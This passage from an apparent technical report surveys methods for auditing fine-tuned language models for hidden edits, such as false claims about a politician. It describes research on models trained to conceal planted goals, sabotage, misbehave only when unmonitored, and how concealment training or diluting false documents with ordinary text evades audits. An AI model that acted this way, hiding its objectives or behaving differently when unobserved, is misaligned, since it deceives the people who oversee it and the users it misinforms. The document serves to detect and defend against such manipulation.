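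In their main test, Gao and colleagues took 25 prompts, each asking the model to continue a passage from Wikipedia, and collected an average of ten answers per prompt from each of the two models. They compared answers to the same prompt by counting the positions at which both had the same token. If *k* is that count, *P* the trusted model and *Q* the one under test, the distance between them is

$$\text{MMD} = \mathbb{E}_{P,P}[k] + \mathbb{E}_{Q,Q}[k] - 2\,\mathbb{E}_{P,Q}[k]$$

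The first two terms measure how much each model's answers resemble one another, and the last term measures how much the two models' answers resemble each other. MMD stands for maximum mean discrepancy. The distance between identical models is zero, apart from chance. Gao and colleagues drew both sets of answers from the trusted model and repeated the calculation 1,000 times to find out how large chance differences can be.

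At a 5% false-alarm rate, the test detected compression and watermarking with a median success rate of 77.4%. When Gao and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 1,000 code samples for 42 steps at a low learning rate, the test also detected that change more than half the time, even though its prompts had nothing to do with code.

They then tested 31 commercial services from nine companies, covering four Llama models. Eleven differed from the weights Meta had published, even though the test allowed for two common levels of numerical precision. The false-alarm rate was 1% per service, so chance alone would explain about 0.3 failures out of 31. To keep that rate for the two smallest models, which they tested on three sets of prompts, they divided it by three for each set. Some services were about as far from the published model as an entirely different model would be. No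 audit with a single set of prompts cost more than $1. The test does not show why a service differs, and the reason could be innocent, such as compression to save money.

A verifier could use this test to check whether the model on the developer's website is the one people can download. The test would need to include questions about the politician to find false answers that come from the serving system, because Wikipedia passages are unlikely to trigger them. Zhu and colleagues (2025) proposed a related test, which *DiFR* (2025) describes. Their test takes only one answer per prompt from the service and compares it with about 100 from a local copy of the model. If the service runs the same model, its word choices should be spread evenly across the local copy's ranking.

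To check the claim about training, however, the verifier should test whether the update is further from the reference runs than those runs are from one another. An honest update differs from its base model by design, and two honest runs with different seeds also differ slightly, so with enough samples an equality test would reject every honest update. Even the comparison with reference runs would miss three false answers among thousands of normal ones, because the distance is an average over all the prompts.

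Another option is to have a language model describe how the two models' answers differ. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, gave pairs of models the same 1,000 prompts from real conversations. A language model listed the differences between each pair of answers, grouped similar ones and summarised each group as a hypothesis, which the researchers tested on 500 further prompts. This worked well for broad changes. The method identified harmful advice from a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice, even though the model gave such advice on only 3.4% of the new prompts. It also found an undocumented change between two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, in which the share of answers containing tables rose from 0.7% to 13.9%.

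But the method missed one model's assumption that its user was a woman, which Kempf and colleagues already knew about. The model never stated this assumption in its answers, and only a few of the prompts could have brought it out. The method instead detected that the answers had become shorter and worse, which were real side effects of the fine-tuning. It would probably also miss a hidden edit about one politician unless the prompts mentioned her.

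### When the model has learned to hide it

Verifiers can also ask the model about itself, such as whether it has any biases, but a developer can prepare for this too. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model on synthetic documents about 52 supposed biases of reward models, which score a model's answers during training. According to the documents, reward models give higher scores to answers that recommend films, put chocolate in recipes or write whole numbers with a decimal point. Marks and colleagues then trained the model to act on these false beliefs and to conceal that it was doing so.

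Four teams investigated the model without knowing its secret, and three of them found it. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) reports that some investigators failed even after tens of hours of work. The paper's own logit-based method detects about a third of the 52 biases.

Marks and colleagues found information about the biases by using two kinds of prompt. It appeared in 1.2% of samples when the model was made to write the user's next message instead of its own, and in 11.4% when the model continued a text about an assistant that behaves strangely. By the 3/*f* rule, about 250 samples of the first kind or 26 of the second would give a 95% chance of finding some.

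In a replication, *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) planted the same 52 beliefs in a different model, Llama 3.3 70B, and trained it against automated attempts to extract the secret. Both tricks worked before this concealment training but almost never afterwards. They tried each trick only 100 times, and the first trick's earlier success rate of 1.2% would produce no successes in 30% of such experiments, so its result is weak evidence. The second trick's fall from 11.4% to nearly zero is too large to be chance.

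The model in the replication still put decimal points in whole numbers and recommended films, but it no longer explained why. Similarly, a developer who wants to mislead voters can't hide the false answers from ordinary users, since the answers have to reach them to have any effect. A verifier therefore has a better chance of detecting a hidden edit by testing the model's factual answers than by asking it about its training.

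### Auditing agents

Since 2025, researchers have increasingly used other language models to do the questioning. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (July 2025), Anthropic researchers tested an agent on the model with the 52 beliefs. It found the secret 13% of the time on its own, and 42% of the time when they ran many copies and pooled the findings. But this agent could do more than prompt the model, and the tools that helped most were a search of the training data and methods for reading the model's activations. Another of their agents, which held hundreds of conversations in parallel, found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, though people still had to read the many transcripts it marked as worrying.

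Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested agents more broadly in *AuditBench*. They planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, including a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and varied the training to produce 56 models. The models in which Prasanna and colleagues measured how often a behaviour shows come from this set. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and made ten guesses about what was wrong with it, succeeding if any guess was right.

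With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. Its best tool raised this to 58.0%, a higher rate than with any tool that read activations. The tool had another language model write up to 100 varied openings of texts, which the suspect model then continued outside the usual chat format. One reason for the tool's success may be that the agent didn't have to write the openings itself. When it had to, it didn't use the method at all in two-thirds of its runs.

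How often the tools found a planted behaviour depended heavily on how Sheshadri and colleagues had trained the models. When they planted it with documents describing it, the best tool found it more than 80% of the time. When they used example conversations and then the stronger form of concealment training, the average success rate across all tools was 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. False news articles are more like the documents than the conversations, so it seems sensible to test for undeclared articles by having the updated model continue the openings of news stories about well-known people. The experiments did not include edits like ROME's.

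These success rates are optimistic in that the agent knew every model had something wrong with it, so they don't measure how often it would accuse an honest one. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a game that did include innocent models. An agent tested five models, three of which had learned to sabotage Anthropic's work, and produced about 2,100 transcripts for each. A human auditor then reviewed the results and judged all five models correctly within two hours.

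The agent's reports and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had usually noticed sabotage in individual transcripts, but it lost the evidence when it combined thousands of them into a summary. A verifier looking for three false answers should read the most suspicious transcripts rather than rely on averages. These saboteurs did not try to hide, so finding them was easier than finding a deliberate edit.

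Prompts work much less well when a behaviour depends on a trigger. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) trained five models to misbehave only when the system prompt indicated that nobody would review their answers, and five matching models to behave normally. They tried ten prompt attacks, collecting 100 answers per model for each attack, and could not distinguish the two groups with any of them.

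A small amount of training could reveal a hidden behaviour. Kane and colleagues trained a random 5% of each model's adjustable weights on examples of a suspected behaviour, and the models that already had it hidden learned it faster. In one open-weight model, this recovered 64% of the effect of full training for a fault the model had (claiming to have run code when it had not) and none for two faults it was not known to have. But the verifier has to guess the behaviour first, and to test this update would need to suspect false stories about convictions, write examples and check whether the updated model learned them faster than the reference runs did. Kane and colleagues tested general habits such as flattery and laziness, so it is uncertain whether the method would work for a single fact.

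Prasanna and colleagues found a way to search for hidden behaviour without guessing what it might be. They trained a copy of the original model to imitate the suspect model's answers to everyday requests, then questioned the copy. With the most direct system prompt, the suspect models revealed their hidden behaviour in 22% of answers on average and their copies in 65%, apparently because the copies learned the behaviour faster than they learned to conceal it. The 65% is the best result from any stage of the copy's training, so it somewhat overstates how well the method works. A verifier with the base model and the update could try this too. The gains were much smaller for models with the stronger concealment training, possibly because those models could no longer describe their own behaviour. If someone edits one matrix by hand, the model may never be able to describe the resulting behaviour.

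## Looking inside the updated model

A verifier who has the weights can study how a model produces an answer as well as the answer itself. Both models in the running example are public, so the simplest check is to compare the two files. If the developer had claimed to change nothing, a single altered matrix would reveal the edit. But 2,000 steps of honest fine-tuning also change nearly every weight, so the verifier has to find a small hidden edit among billions of legitimate changes.

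Researchers have developed two approaches to finding hidden edits. Edit classifiers take one fact at a time and classify it as edited or unedited. Model diffing compares the base model with the updated model and summarises what changed, so it doesn't need a list of facts to check.

### Judging one fact at a time

Planting a fact with an editing method often makes a model unusually confident about it. Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Has this Fact been Edited?*, used this to detect edited facts. They edited 1,000 facts with each of four methods in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, and kept the edits that worked. For each fact, they gave the model an unfinished sentence and recorded its last-layer activations and the 1,000 highest probabilities for the next token. They then trained an AdaBoost classifier, which combines many simple yes-or-no rules and concentrates on the examples that earlier rules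 got wrong. It needed only 126 training examples, half of them edited facts.

The table shows the range of results across two models and two sets of facts. The F1 score combines the share of flagged facts that were edited with the share of edited facts that the classifier flagged. Guessing would score about 50%.

| Editing method | F1 score |
|---|---|
| ROME | 91–98% |
| MEMIT | 74–89% |
| MALMEN | 62–76% |
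| MEND | 54–81% |

ROME and MEMIT make the model more confident about the edited facts and have less effect on other facts, which makes the edits easier to spot. MEND also raises the model's confidence in unedited facts. In the hardest case, removing the activations and using only probabilities raised the classifier's score on MEND edits from 54% to 73%.

The classifier needs labelled examples, but a verifier doesn't know which facts the developer edited. The verifier can instead plant facts in its own copy of the base model and train the classifier on those. *Has this Fact been Edited?* supports this approach. Its classifier, trained on ROME edits to GPT-2 XL, scored 95% on edits to a separately fine-tuned version of that model, compared with 97% on the original.

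The verifier still has to guess the editing method, because each classifier was trained and tested on edits made by the same method. The score can also depend on the kind of fact edited. When the training and test facts came from different datasets, the score for ROME edits stayed above 80%, but the score for MALMEN edits fell as low as 7%. The paper left edits made by fine-tuning to future work, so it provides no evidence about a developer who trained on false articles.

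Even a good classifier produces many false alarms when edits are rare. If the ROME tests contained equal numbers of edited and unedited facts, their results imply that the classifier wrongly flagged between 1.4% and 8.7% of the unedited ones. If the verifier applied it to the 100,000 standard questions about people in the news, it would flag between 1,400 and 8,700 unedited answers and probably the two false ones that those questions cover. At a minute per answer, checking the flagged answers would take between 23 and 145 hours, compared with about 1,700 hours for the full list. The classifier is therefore a useful filter, but a flag is very weak evidence that somebody edited that fact.

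A news update could make the false alarms more common. Honest training should make the model confident about the new finance minister, so a classifier that detects unusual confidence may flag that answer too. The verifier could measure how often this happens by applying the classifier to its reference runs.

Li, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Knowledge Editing Types in Large Language Models*, tried to distinguish malicious edits from harmless ones. They used 275 unedited items and 1,157 edits, including ordinary factual updates, misinformation and biased claims. One of their three editing methods trains a single layer on the new facts, so the study covers a simple form of fine-tuning. They tested eight classifiers. Some used activations, and others used only the question, the answer and the probabilities of the answer's tokens.

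Even the best classifier was wrong 13.82% of the time, and the average F1 score across 92 trials was 74.5%. Sometimes the classifiers only mistook one kind of edit for another. But they had the most trouble recognising unedited facts, which they tended to label as edited. This mistake is especially serious for a verifier, since nearly all the facts it checks will be unedited.

The classifiers recognised ordinary factual updates most easily. This seems encouraging for a news model, though Li and colleagues took these updates from a different dataset than the malicious edits, so the classifiers may have partly learned to recognise that dataset's style. The researchers also tested whether a classifier trained on one editing method works on another. In 111 of 144 comparisons, it kept more than 60% of its original score, so a classifier may still be useful even if it was trained on the wrong method.

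### Reading an edit from the weights

Some newer methods are designed to identify an edit without a list of facts. In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained a model to output the planted answer when given only the edited matrix. They made 600 versions of one matrix, each with a different planted fact, and put them into the model one at a time, always with the same five meaningless tokens as input. They adjusted the other weights in one layer until the model produced each matrix's planted answer, then tested it on matrices not used in training.

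For ROME edits, the method correctly identified the planted answer 91% to 99% of the time, depending on the model. It still succeeded at least 87% of the time when the new edits involved kinds of facts absent from the training examples. In the running example, it might produce the word "fraud", so the verifier would know what to look for but not who is being accused.

Youssef and colleagues also found a way to undo edits, using the fact that any matrix is a sum of rank-one matrices:

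$$W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}$$

Here *u* and *v* are columns of numbers and σ gives the size of each component, from largest to smallest. A ROME edit is a large rank-one matrix, so much of it should be in the first few components. In GPT-2 XL, the largest component pointed in almost the same direction as the edit, with a similarity of 0.98 out of 1. In Llama 3, the edit was spread over several components.

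Removing up to 15 of the largest components restored the model's original next token in 94% of cases for GPT-2 XL, about 80% for GPT-J and Llama 3, and 63% for Qwen2.5. Some restored answers were close to the originals but not identical. Llama 3 originally completed "Tim Tebow plays" with "for the New York Mets". An edit changed the answer to "soccer", and removing the components changed it to "for the New York Jets".

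The same procedure can indicate whether a matrix contains an edit at all. As Youssef and colleagues removed components one by one, edited models changed their continuations of unrelated Wikipedia passages more often than unedited ones did. GPT-J gave an average of 2.5 different continuations per passage if edited and 1.4 if not. The gap was smaller for Llama 3, which averaged 1.8 if edited and 1.4 if not. The planted fact was the only change to the model in these experiments. In the running example, 2,000 steps of news training also change the matrix, possibly including its largest components.

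In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) found that ROME and MEMIT edits depend on a common subset of weights, whichever fact they change. They trained a single mask that switches off some of the edited weights, and it reversed more than 70% of edits that were not used to train it. A verifier could apply such a mask to the update, repeat its questions and look for answers that change back. If the model stopped answering that a court convicted the politician, the verifier would have good reason to suspect an edit of this kind. But the verifier would again need to ask about the edited fact.

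The weights are more revealing if the developer says it used LoRA. At rank 16, as in the earlier LoRA example, each trained matrix should differ from the base model's by at most 16 rank-one components, plus small rounding errors. A ROME edit to the same matrix would normally add a seventeenth, and an edit elsewhere would change a matrix that should be identical in both models. This check takes minutes and doesn't require asking the model any questions. But it can't detect false articles in the LoRA training data, and it doesn't work for full fine-tuning, which can change a matrix in all 4,096 directions.

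### A trace in unrelated text

The verifier needs different evidence if the developer trained the model on false articles instead of altering a matrix by hand. Fine-tuning on a narrow subject shifts a model's activations even on text about other subjects. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) introduces a simple way to read this shift, called the Activation Difference Lens.

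They take 10,000 passages of ordinary web text and run the first five tokens of each through both models. At each position, they subtract the base model's activations in the middle layer from the fine-tuned model's, and average the result over all the passages:

$$\bar{\delta}_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(h_j^{\text{tuned}}(x_n) - h_j^{\text{base}}(x_n)\right), \qquad j = 1,\dots,5$$

Here *h* is the list of activations at position *j* of passage *xₙ*, and *N* is 10,000. Differences specific to one passage mostly cancel out, leaving the shift that all the passages share.

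The next step is to turn this list of numbers into words. The logit lens feeds the shift directly into the final part of the model, which converts activations into token scores. Patchscope inserts the shift while the model processes a prompt that repeats tokens, and records which token the model produces next. One test model had learned to prefer cats by training only on sequences of numbers. The tokens Patchscope recorded for that model included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty".

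Minder and colleagues also use the shift to steer the fine-tuned model. While the model answers ordinary requests, they add a multiple of the shift to its activations at every token, choosing the largest multiple that still gives coherent text. This exaggerates what the fine-tuning taught. For example, they steered a model that had been fine-tuned on false facts about baking. When they asked it for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote about a method for making cakes.

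They tested the method on 33 fine-tuned models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. Twenty of these had learned false facts from synthetic documents, which makes them fairly similar to a model trained on false news. An agent based on GPT-5 received the token lists and the steered answers and tried to work out what each model had learned. Another language model graded the agent's descriptions from 1 to 5. For the false-fact models, naming the subject earned a 2, and a higher grade required specific claims, such as the recommended oven temperature.

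| What the agent could use | Found the broad aim (grade 2 or higher) | Found the details (grade 4 or higher) |
|---|---|---|
| Activation differences and 5 prompts | 91% | 30% |
| Activation differences only | 82% | 24% |
| 50 prompts, without activation differences | 39% | 1% |

With the activation differences, the agent found the broad aim more than twice as often and the details about 30 times as often. Finding the broad aim of a news update is of little use, because the developer already claims that the model trained on political news. The verifier needs the details, and even the best agent found those for less than a third of the models.

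### How ordinary text hides the trace

The trace seems to be a form of overfitting. If every training document is about baking, a model can predict the documents better by always shifting its activations towards baking. Minder and colleagues tested this explanation by replacing the shifted part of the activations with the base model's values. The models became worse at predicting the fine-tuning documents. Two of the three also became better at predicting ordinary text, as expected if the shift is overfitting.

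Training on varied data does not reward a constant shift. Minder and colleagues mixed 40,000 documents containing false facts with different amounts of ordinary web text. Adding one ordinary text for every ten documents with false facts weakened the trace considerably. In a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, the trace fell to the level of an unmodified model. With equal amounts of the two kinds of text, no agent had an average grade above 2 in any setting. The added text also made the models learn the false facts less firmly, but this effect was much smaller in the other two models than in Llama.

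The trace was weaker in models adapted to a field of knowledge, and there was little or none in models that had undergone broad fine-tuning for chat. A model trained on 100,000 varied news articles would probably fall somewhere in between. If 200 of the articles repeat false stories about the politician, there are 499 other articles for each false one. That ratio is about 250 times as high as in the most diluted mixture in the experiment, which had two ordinary texts per false document.

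The comparison is imperfect because a few hundred documents may also be too few to plant a belief reliably. When Minder and colleagues used fewer training documents, the trace became weaker, but so did the model's belief in the false facts. A developer can check whether the model has learned the three answers and add more articles if it hasn't, so the verifier can't assume a faint trace is harmless.

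A large amount of honest training does not hide every later edit. Minder and colleagues compared some of the models with an earlier version that hadn't yet learned to chat, so the activation differences reflected both the chat training and the false facts. The agent did about as well as before. This suggests that the method is more likely to detect training on false articles when it happens in a separate round after the news training than when the same articles are mixed in with honest ones.

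### Counting the tokens that training raises

Diff Mining, the method that Kocher and colleagues developed, compares logits instead of activations. For a passage *x* and a possible next token *v*, it calculates how much the fine-tuning raised that token's score:

$$\Delta_v(x) = \ell_v^{\text{tuned}}(x) - \ell_v^{\text{base}}(x)$$

At each position in a set of ordinary texts, the method selects the *K* tokens whose scores rose most, then counts how often each token was selected. The recommended settings use the first 30 positions of 1,000 texts and a *K* of 100.

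Here is a small invented example with five possible tokens and a *K* of 2. The numbers are the changes in each token's score.

| Text so far | minister | fraud | umbrella | garlic | Tuesday |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Take an" | +0.6 | +0.9 | +0.1 | −0.2 | 0.0 |
| "Chop the" | +0.7 | +0.5 | −0.1 | +0.8 | +0.1 |
| "We met on" | +0.4 | +0.6 | 0.0 | −0.3 | +0.3 |

The two largest increases are "fraud" and "minister" in the first and third rows, and "garlic" and "minister" in the second. The final count is three for "minister", two for "fraud" and one for "garlic". Neither model would ever continue "Take an" with "fraud", so the change would not show up in the updated model's answers. Diff Mining can detect it because it uses every token's score, even when the token is far too unlikely to appear.

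This makes the method more sensitive than the Activation Difference Lens. Kocher and colleagues compared the two on a 1.7-billion-parameter model with false beliefs about baking, using mixtures with zero to two ordinary texts per false document. Diff Mining found more relevant tokens and led to better agent grades with every mixture. Diff Mining also needs only logits, so a developer could allow the test without releasing the weights. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the calculation on 30,000 positions would take about a second of chip time.

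Kocher and colleagues applied the method to the replication of the model with 52 hidden beliefs. About a third of the beliefs had matching tokens, including "chocolate", "decimal" and "atomic". "Chocolate" was among the 100 biggest increases at 12.5% of positions.

An investigator who didn't already know the beliefs would find the results harder to interpret. The token "1" ranked just above "chocolate", and "for" ranked above "poetry", which was related to one of the beliefs. Even a relevant token identifies only a subject. "Chocolate" could come from honest training on recipes, and a politician's name from honest training on news.

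The reference text also affects the results. With multilingual text, Diff Mining found many words for colours, which matched a belief about answers in Spanish. With school maths problems, it found "odds" and "probability", which matched another belief. A verifier who suspects false stories about public figures should therefore include text about public figures.

If a model has learned about several subjects, their tokens can be mixed together in the list. Kocher and colleagues separated them with non-negative matrix factorisation, which groups tokens whose scores tend to rise in the same places. They tried it on a model with false beliefs about both baking and programming. One group contained words about cakes, another contained mainly words about code, and a third contained almost entirely capitalised fragments from the headings of the training documents. In a news update, "convicted", "fraud"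 and "trial" might form a similar group, although honest reports about other people's trials would probably contribute to it.

### From differences to sentences

A description such as "an article that accuses a politician of fraud" would be more useful to a verifier than a list of tokens. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) tried to produce such descriptions in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*. A natural language autoencoder has two parts. The first turns a model's activations into a short text, and the second estimates the activations from that text. Researchers train the parts together and reward accurate estimates, so the text has to contain information about the activations.

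The autoencoder is trained on activations from a single model, so it wasn't clear whether it could describe the difference between two models. Blasi Núñez and colleagues first checked whether it could handle arithmetic on activations. They used analogies such as king − man + woman, whose expected answer is "queen". When they took the activations at the words themselves, the descriptions contained the right answer 80% to 87% of the time.

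They then described the differences between four original models and versions fine-tuned to conceal a secret word. The prompts never mentioned the word or asked about it, yet the descriptions revealed it for most of the fine-tuned models. The signal was often strongest in tokens before the user's message. The activations there are the same whatever the user asks, so the verifier doesn't have to find the right question.

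The autoencoder was less successful at describing broad behaviour. In a test on three models that gave bad advice, an agent using its descriptions averaged 2.67 out of 5, compared with 3.55 for an agent using the Activation Difference Lens and 1.80 for one that could only question the models. Most of the autoencoder's descriptions began with the style and format of a text, such as a blog article, and mentioned the subject only in passing. The agent focused on what was repeated most and often missed the bad advice. A news update would probably cause the same problem, with hundreds of descriptions of journalistic prose and very few mentions of the politician.

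Further training can make the descriptions more specific. Blasi Núñez and colleagues rewarded the autoencoder for naming the secret words of six models and tested it on seven others. The training raised the share of descriptions containing the right word from 9% to 36% for a 7-billion-parameter model, but only from 6% to 10% for a 12-billion-parameter model.

The autoencoder also produced false leads. Its descriptions often included "book" and, less often, "song" for models with completely different secrets. Blasi Núñez and colleagues discovered this by comparing descriptions across models. The method works only if the fine-tuning is fairly light, and it became unusable on a version of Qwen2.5 trained on more than 5.5 trillion additional tokens, mostly code. The news update trains on only about 80 million tokens, so an autoencoder made for the base model would probably still work.

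Other methods learn a dictionary of recurring patterns in the activations of both models and look for patterns that changed. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, used ten models with 1 billion to 9 billion parameters to test a version designed for narrow fine-tuning. It outperformed earlier dictionary methods but only matched simpler methods, so a verifier has little reason to start with it.

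### Telling an edited news update from an honest one

An honest news update should also make the politician's name more prominent. If the declared articles mention her 3,000 times, her surname and words such as "minister" and "court" may all rank highly when the verifier compares the updated model with the base model. This would only confirm the undisputed fact that the model learned from news.

Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, showed that comparing a fine-tuned model with its base model can be misleading. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model to have five hidden behaviours, including a negative view of Elon Musk in response to prompts about him. For each behaviour, they also trained a control model on the same prompts with normal answers. They used one method to search for the words that trigger a hidden behaviour, and it sometimes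 ranked the right word first or second. But it ranked the same word just as highly in the control model, because both models had learned to respond to prompts containing it. In another model, refusal words also looked like evidence of a hidden behaviour until the researchers compared that model with its control.

The best method Petrowitsch and colleagues tested was a weight comparison. It splits the change in each of several weight matrices into rank-one components, as in the formula above, and estimates which tokens the largest components make more likely. A word related to the hidden behaviour appeared among the first ten tokens in 11 of 12 settings, some of which used models altered to make detection harder. But they chose the relevant words in advance, whereas a verifier would have to recognise them without knowing the behaviour. No single method withstood all their attempts at evasion,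 so a verifier should use several.

*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 review of interpretability research, describes another way to work out which differences come from fine-tuning. Researchers take a dictionary of the base model's activation patterns and adapt it in stages to separate the effect of showing the model new text from the effect of changing its weights. A pattern that appears only with both the new text and the new weights probably comes from the fine-tuning. This would help a verifier identify what the model learned during the update, but not whether it learned this from the declared articles.

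To answer that question, the verifier can apply Diff Mining to the update and to each of 19 reference runs, comparing each with the base model. The table uses invented results to show the share of positions at which each token is among the 100 biggest increases.

| Token and reference text | 19 reference runs | Update |
|---|---|---|
| "minister", in general web text | 31–36% | 34% |
| The politician's surname, in general web text | 9–13% | 12% |
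| "fraud", in general web text | 1–3% | 2% |
| "fraud", in sentences that mention the politician | 2–5% | 41% |

The first three results are normal for a model trained on these articles, even though her surname has become much more prominent than in the base model. Only the last result suggests an edit, and the verifier would miss it if they used only general web text.

Text about the person the edit concerns is especially important for finding a ROME edit. Such edits barely affect ordinary text, so the average activation difference on unrelated passages would be close to zero. Kempf and colleagues had a similar problem even with internal access. Their dictionary method missed the assumption that the user was a woman, as did their comparison of written answers.

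The verifier could prepare 100 sentences about each of the 2,000 people most often in the news. At 30 tokens per sentence, that is 6 million tokens, or about three and a half minutes of chip time per model. Testing all 21 models (the base model, the update and 19 reference runs) would take a little over an hour, plus the two days needed to train the reference runs. To limit false alarms, the verifier should again reduce the results to one score per model, such as the largest unexplained increase for any person.

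If "fraud" stands out next to the politician's name, the verifier can check whether the updated model generates the claim that a court convicted her, whether the reference models also generate it, and whether any declared article supports it. But the verifier may not be able to tell from the finished weights whether the false answer came from an edit after step 2,000 or from 50 undeclared articles halfway through the run.

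## Checking a training record after the fact

A training record might show where a false answer came from when the finished weights do not. If the developer hands over its checkpoints, its settings and the order of the articles, the verifier can repeat parts of the run and check whether they produce the recorded weights.

### Proof-of-learning

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) proposed this kind of check in *Proof-of-Learning* for other purposes, namely to settle disputes over who had trained a model and to let companies spread training across computers they did not trust. The trainer saves a checkpoint every *k* steps and records the settings, which data went into each batch, and a cryptographic signature of that data. The verifier loads one checkpoint, repeats the next *k* steps with the recorded batches, and measures how far the result is from the next checkpoint.

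The retrained weights will rarely match the recorded ones exactly, because chips and their software introduce tiny rounding differences that grow very large over a whole run. Jia and colleagues trained a small image classifier twice with the same starting weights and the same batches. The two final models were about 96% as far apart as two models trained from different starting weights. When they restarted from the recorded weights at every step, the error was only 0.1%. A verifier therefore has to check a run in short segments, each starting from a recorded checkpoint.

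To save computing power, the verifier repeats only the segments in which the weights changed most. This makes sense against a thief who invents a history for a stolen model, because the invented checkpoints must include large weight changes. But it is a poor way to look for a hidden edit, which the developer can keep small. Jia and colleagues also aimed only to make forgery take at least as much work as honest training, which would not deter someone who wants to mislead voters and can repeat the run in two hours. Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026) recount in *SciCheck* that later work showed the method missed even this aim, because forgers can produce records that pass the check with less work than honest training.

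Fine-tuning raises a further problem because the run starts from weights that somebody else may have tampered with. Even a perfect record of the 2,000 steps would not reveal edits to the base model. Jia and colleagues therefore proposed a "chain of trust", in which the trainer also supplies a record for the base model, another for any model before that, and so on back to random starting weights. The chance that an honest chain passes is the product of the chances for each record, so if each record passes 99% of the time, a chain of five passes about 95% of the time.

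### Proof-of-training-data

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, set a goal much closer to the verifier's. They define a proof-of-training-data as a protocol that lets a trainer convince a verifier which data produced a model. Suppose the trainer used the dataset *D*\* and obtained the weights *W*\*. The protocol has to satisfy two requirements:

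$$\Pr[\text{accept } D^*, W^*] \ge 1-\delta_1, \qquad \Pr[\text{reject } D, W^*] \ge 1-\delta_2 \ \text{ for any false report } D \ne D^*$$

Both δs are small. The requirement on false reports must hold against any trainer with a feasible amount of computing power, including one who uses more of it to falsify the report than to train the model.

A literal reading of this definition covers a dataset that differs by a single article. Choi and colleagues offer practical tests but do not claim to meet the definition. They say an efficient verifier will almost certainly miss a false report that differs in only a few data points.

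They split the problem into two conditions. Faithfulness means that the verifier can detect checkpoints that could not have come from training on the declared data. A developer who invents half of the checkpoints violates this condition. Uniqueness means that the developer cannot find another dataset on which honest training would produce the same weights. A developer violates it by training on false articles and then finding an innocent set of articles that would have produced the same weights. Every replay would then succeed even though the record is false.

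The main test of faithfulness is replay. If *W*ᵢ₋₁ and *W*ᵢ are the recorded checkpoints at the start and end of a segment, and *Ŵ*ᵢ is the verifier's own result, the normalised replay error is

$$e_i = \frac{\lVert \hat W_i - W_i \rVert}{\tfrac12\left(\lVert \hat W_i - W_{i-1} \rVert + \lVert W_i - W_{i-1} \rVert\right)}$$

The error is the distance between the final weights of the recorded segment and those of its replay, divided by the average distance the two runs moved the weights. If each run moved the weights by 10 units and the two results are 0.2 units apart, the error is 2%. The segment passes if its error is below a tolerance the verifier set by repeating honest training.

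### Testing what each checkpoint remembers

Replaying everything is too expensive for the huge runs that Choi and colleagues had in mind, so they also developed a cheap test for every segment. It relies on the fact that a model predicts a text slightly better just after training on it. For a text *d* and a checkpoint *W*, the memorisation score is

$$M(d, W) = \underset{d' \in D_v}{\text{average}}\; L(d', W) - L(d, W)$$

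where *L* is the prediction error and *Dᵥ* is a set of similar texts that the trainer held back. The table shows how this might look for the articles in segment 7 of the news run, using invented numbers.

| | Checkpoint 6 | Checkpoint 7 | Checkpoint 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error on held-back articles | 2.50 | 2.49 | 2.49 |
| Average error on segment 7's articles | 2.50 | 2.41 | 2.43 |
| Memorisation score | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.06 |

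The score jumps at checkpoint 7, right after the model trained on these articles, and then starts to fade. If the jump is missing, the model probably did not train on them at that point.

Choi and colleagues found this pattern in a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2. They trained it for 18,000 steps on 8.8 billion tokens of web text and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. They also found the pattern in Pythia, a family of open models whose developers published the exact order of the training data. The pattern was clearer in larger models and fainter near the end of training, when each step changes the weights less.

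A sample of 1% of the texts was usually enough. For each segment, the verifier computes the error on four sets of texts of that size. Computing the error on a text takes about a third as much computation as training on it, so the check takes 4 × 1% ÷ 3, or about 1.3%, of the computation used for the original run.

The test detected two kinds of fake record. In the first, the trainer joins the early checkpoints of an honest run to the late checkpoints of another run, which could have included anything. The weights jump at the join, and the later checkpoints show no sign of having memorised the texts declared before it. In the second, the trainer hides the jump by adding artificial checkpoints, each a weighted average of the weights on either side. Averaging weights does not train a model on any texts, so these checkpoints lack the expected sharp rise in memorisation.

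### An order that the trainer cannot choose

Uniqueness needs a different safeguard. Earlier research showed that a trainer who knows the current weights can construct a batch, or reorder existing data, so that the next step moves the weights in a chosen direction. Choi and colleagues prevent this by deriving the order of the data from the data itself.

They use a hash function, which turns any file into a short fingerprint. Changing the file at all gives an unrelated fingerprint, and nobody can practically work backwards to construct a file with a desired one. The trainer hashes each of the texts *d*₁ to *dₐ*, joins the results together with a number of its own choosing, *r*, and hashes them again:

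$$s = H\big(H(d_1) \circ H(d_2) \circ \dots \circ H(d_a) \circ r\big)$$

The result, *s*, is the random seed that fixes the order of the texts and, when training starts from scratch, the starting weights.

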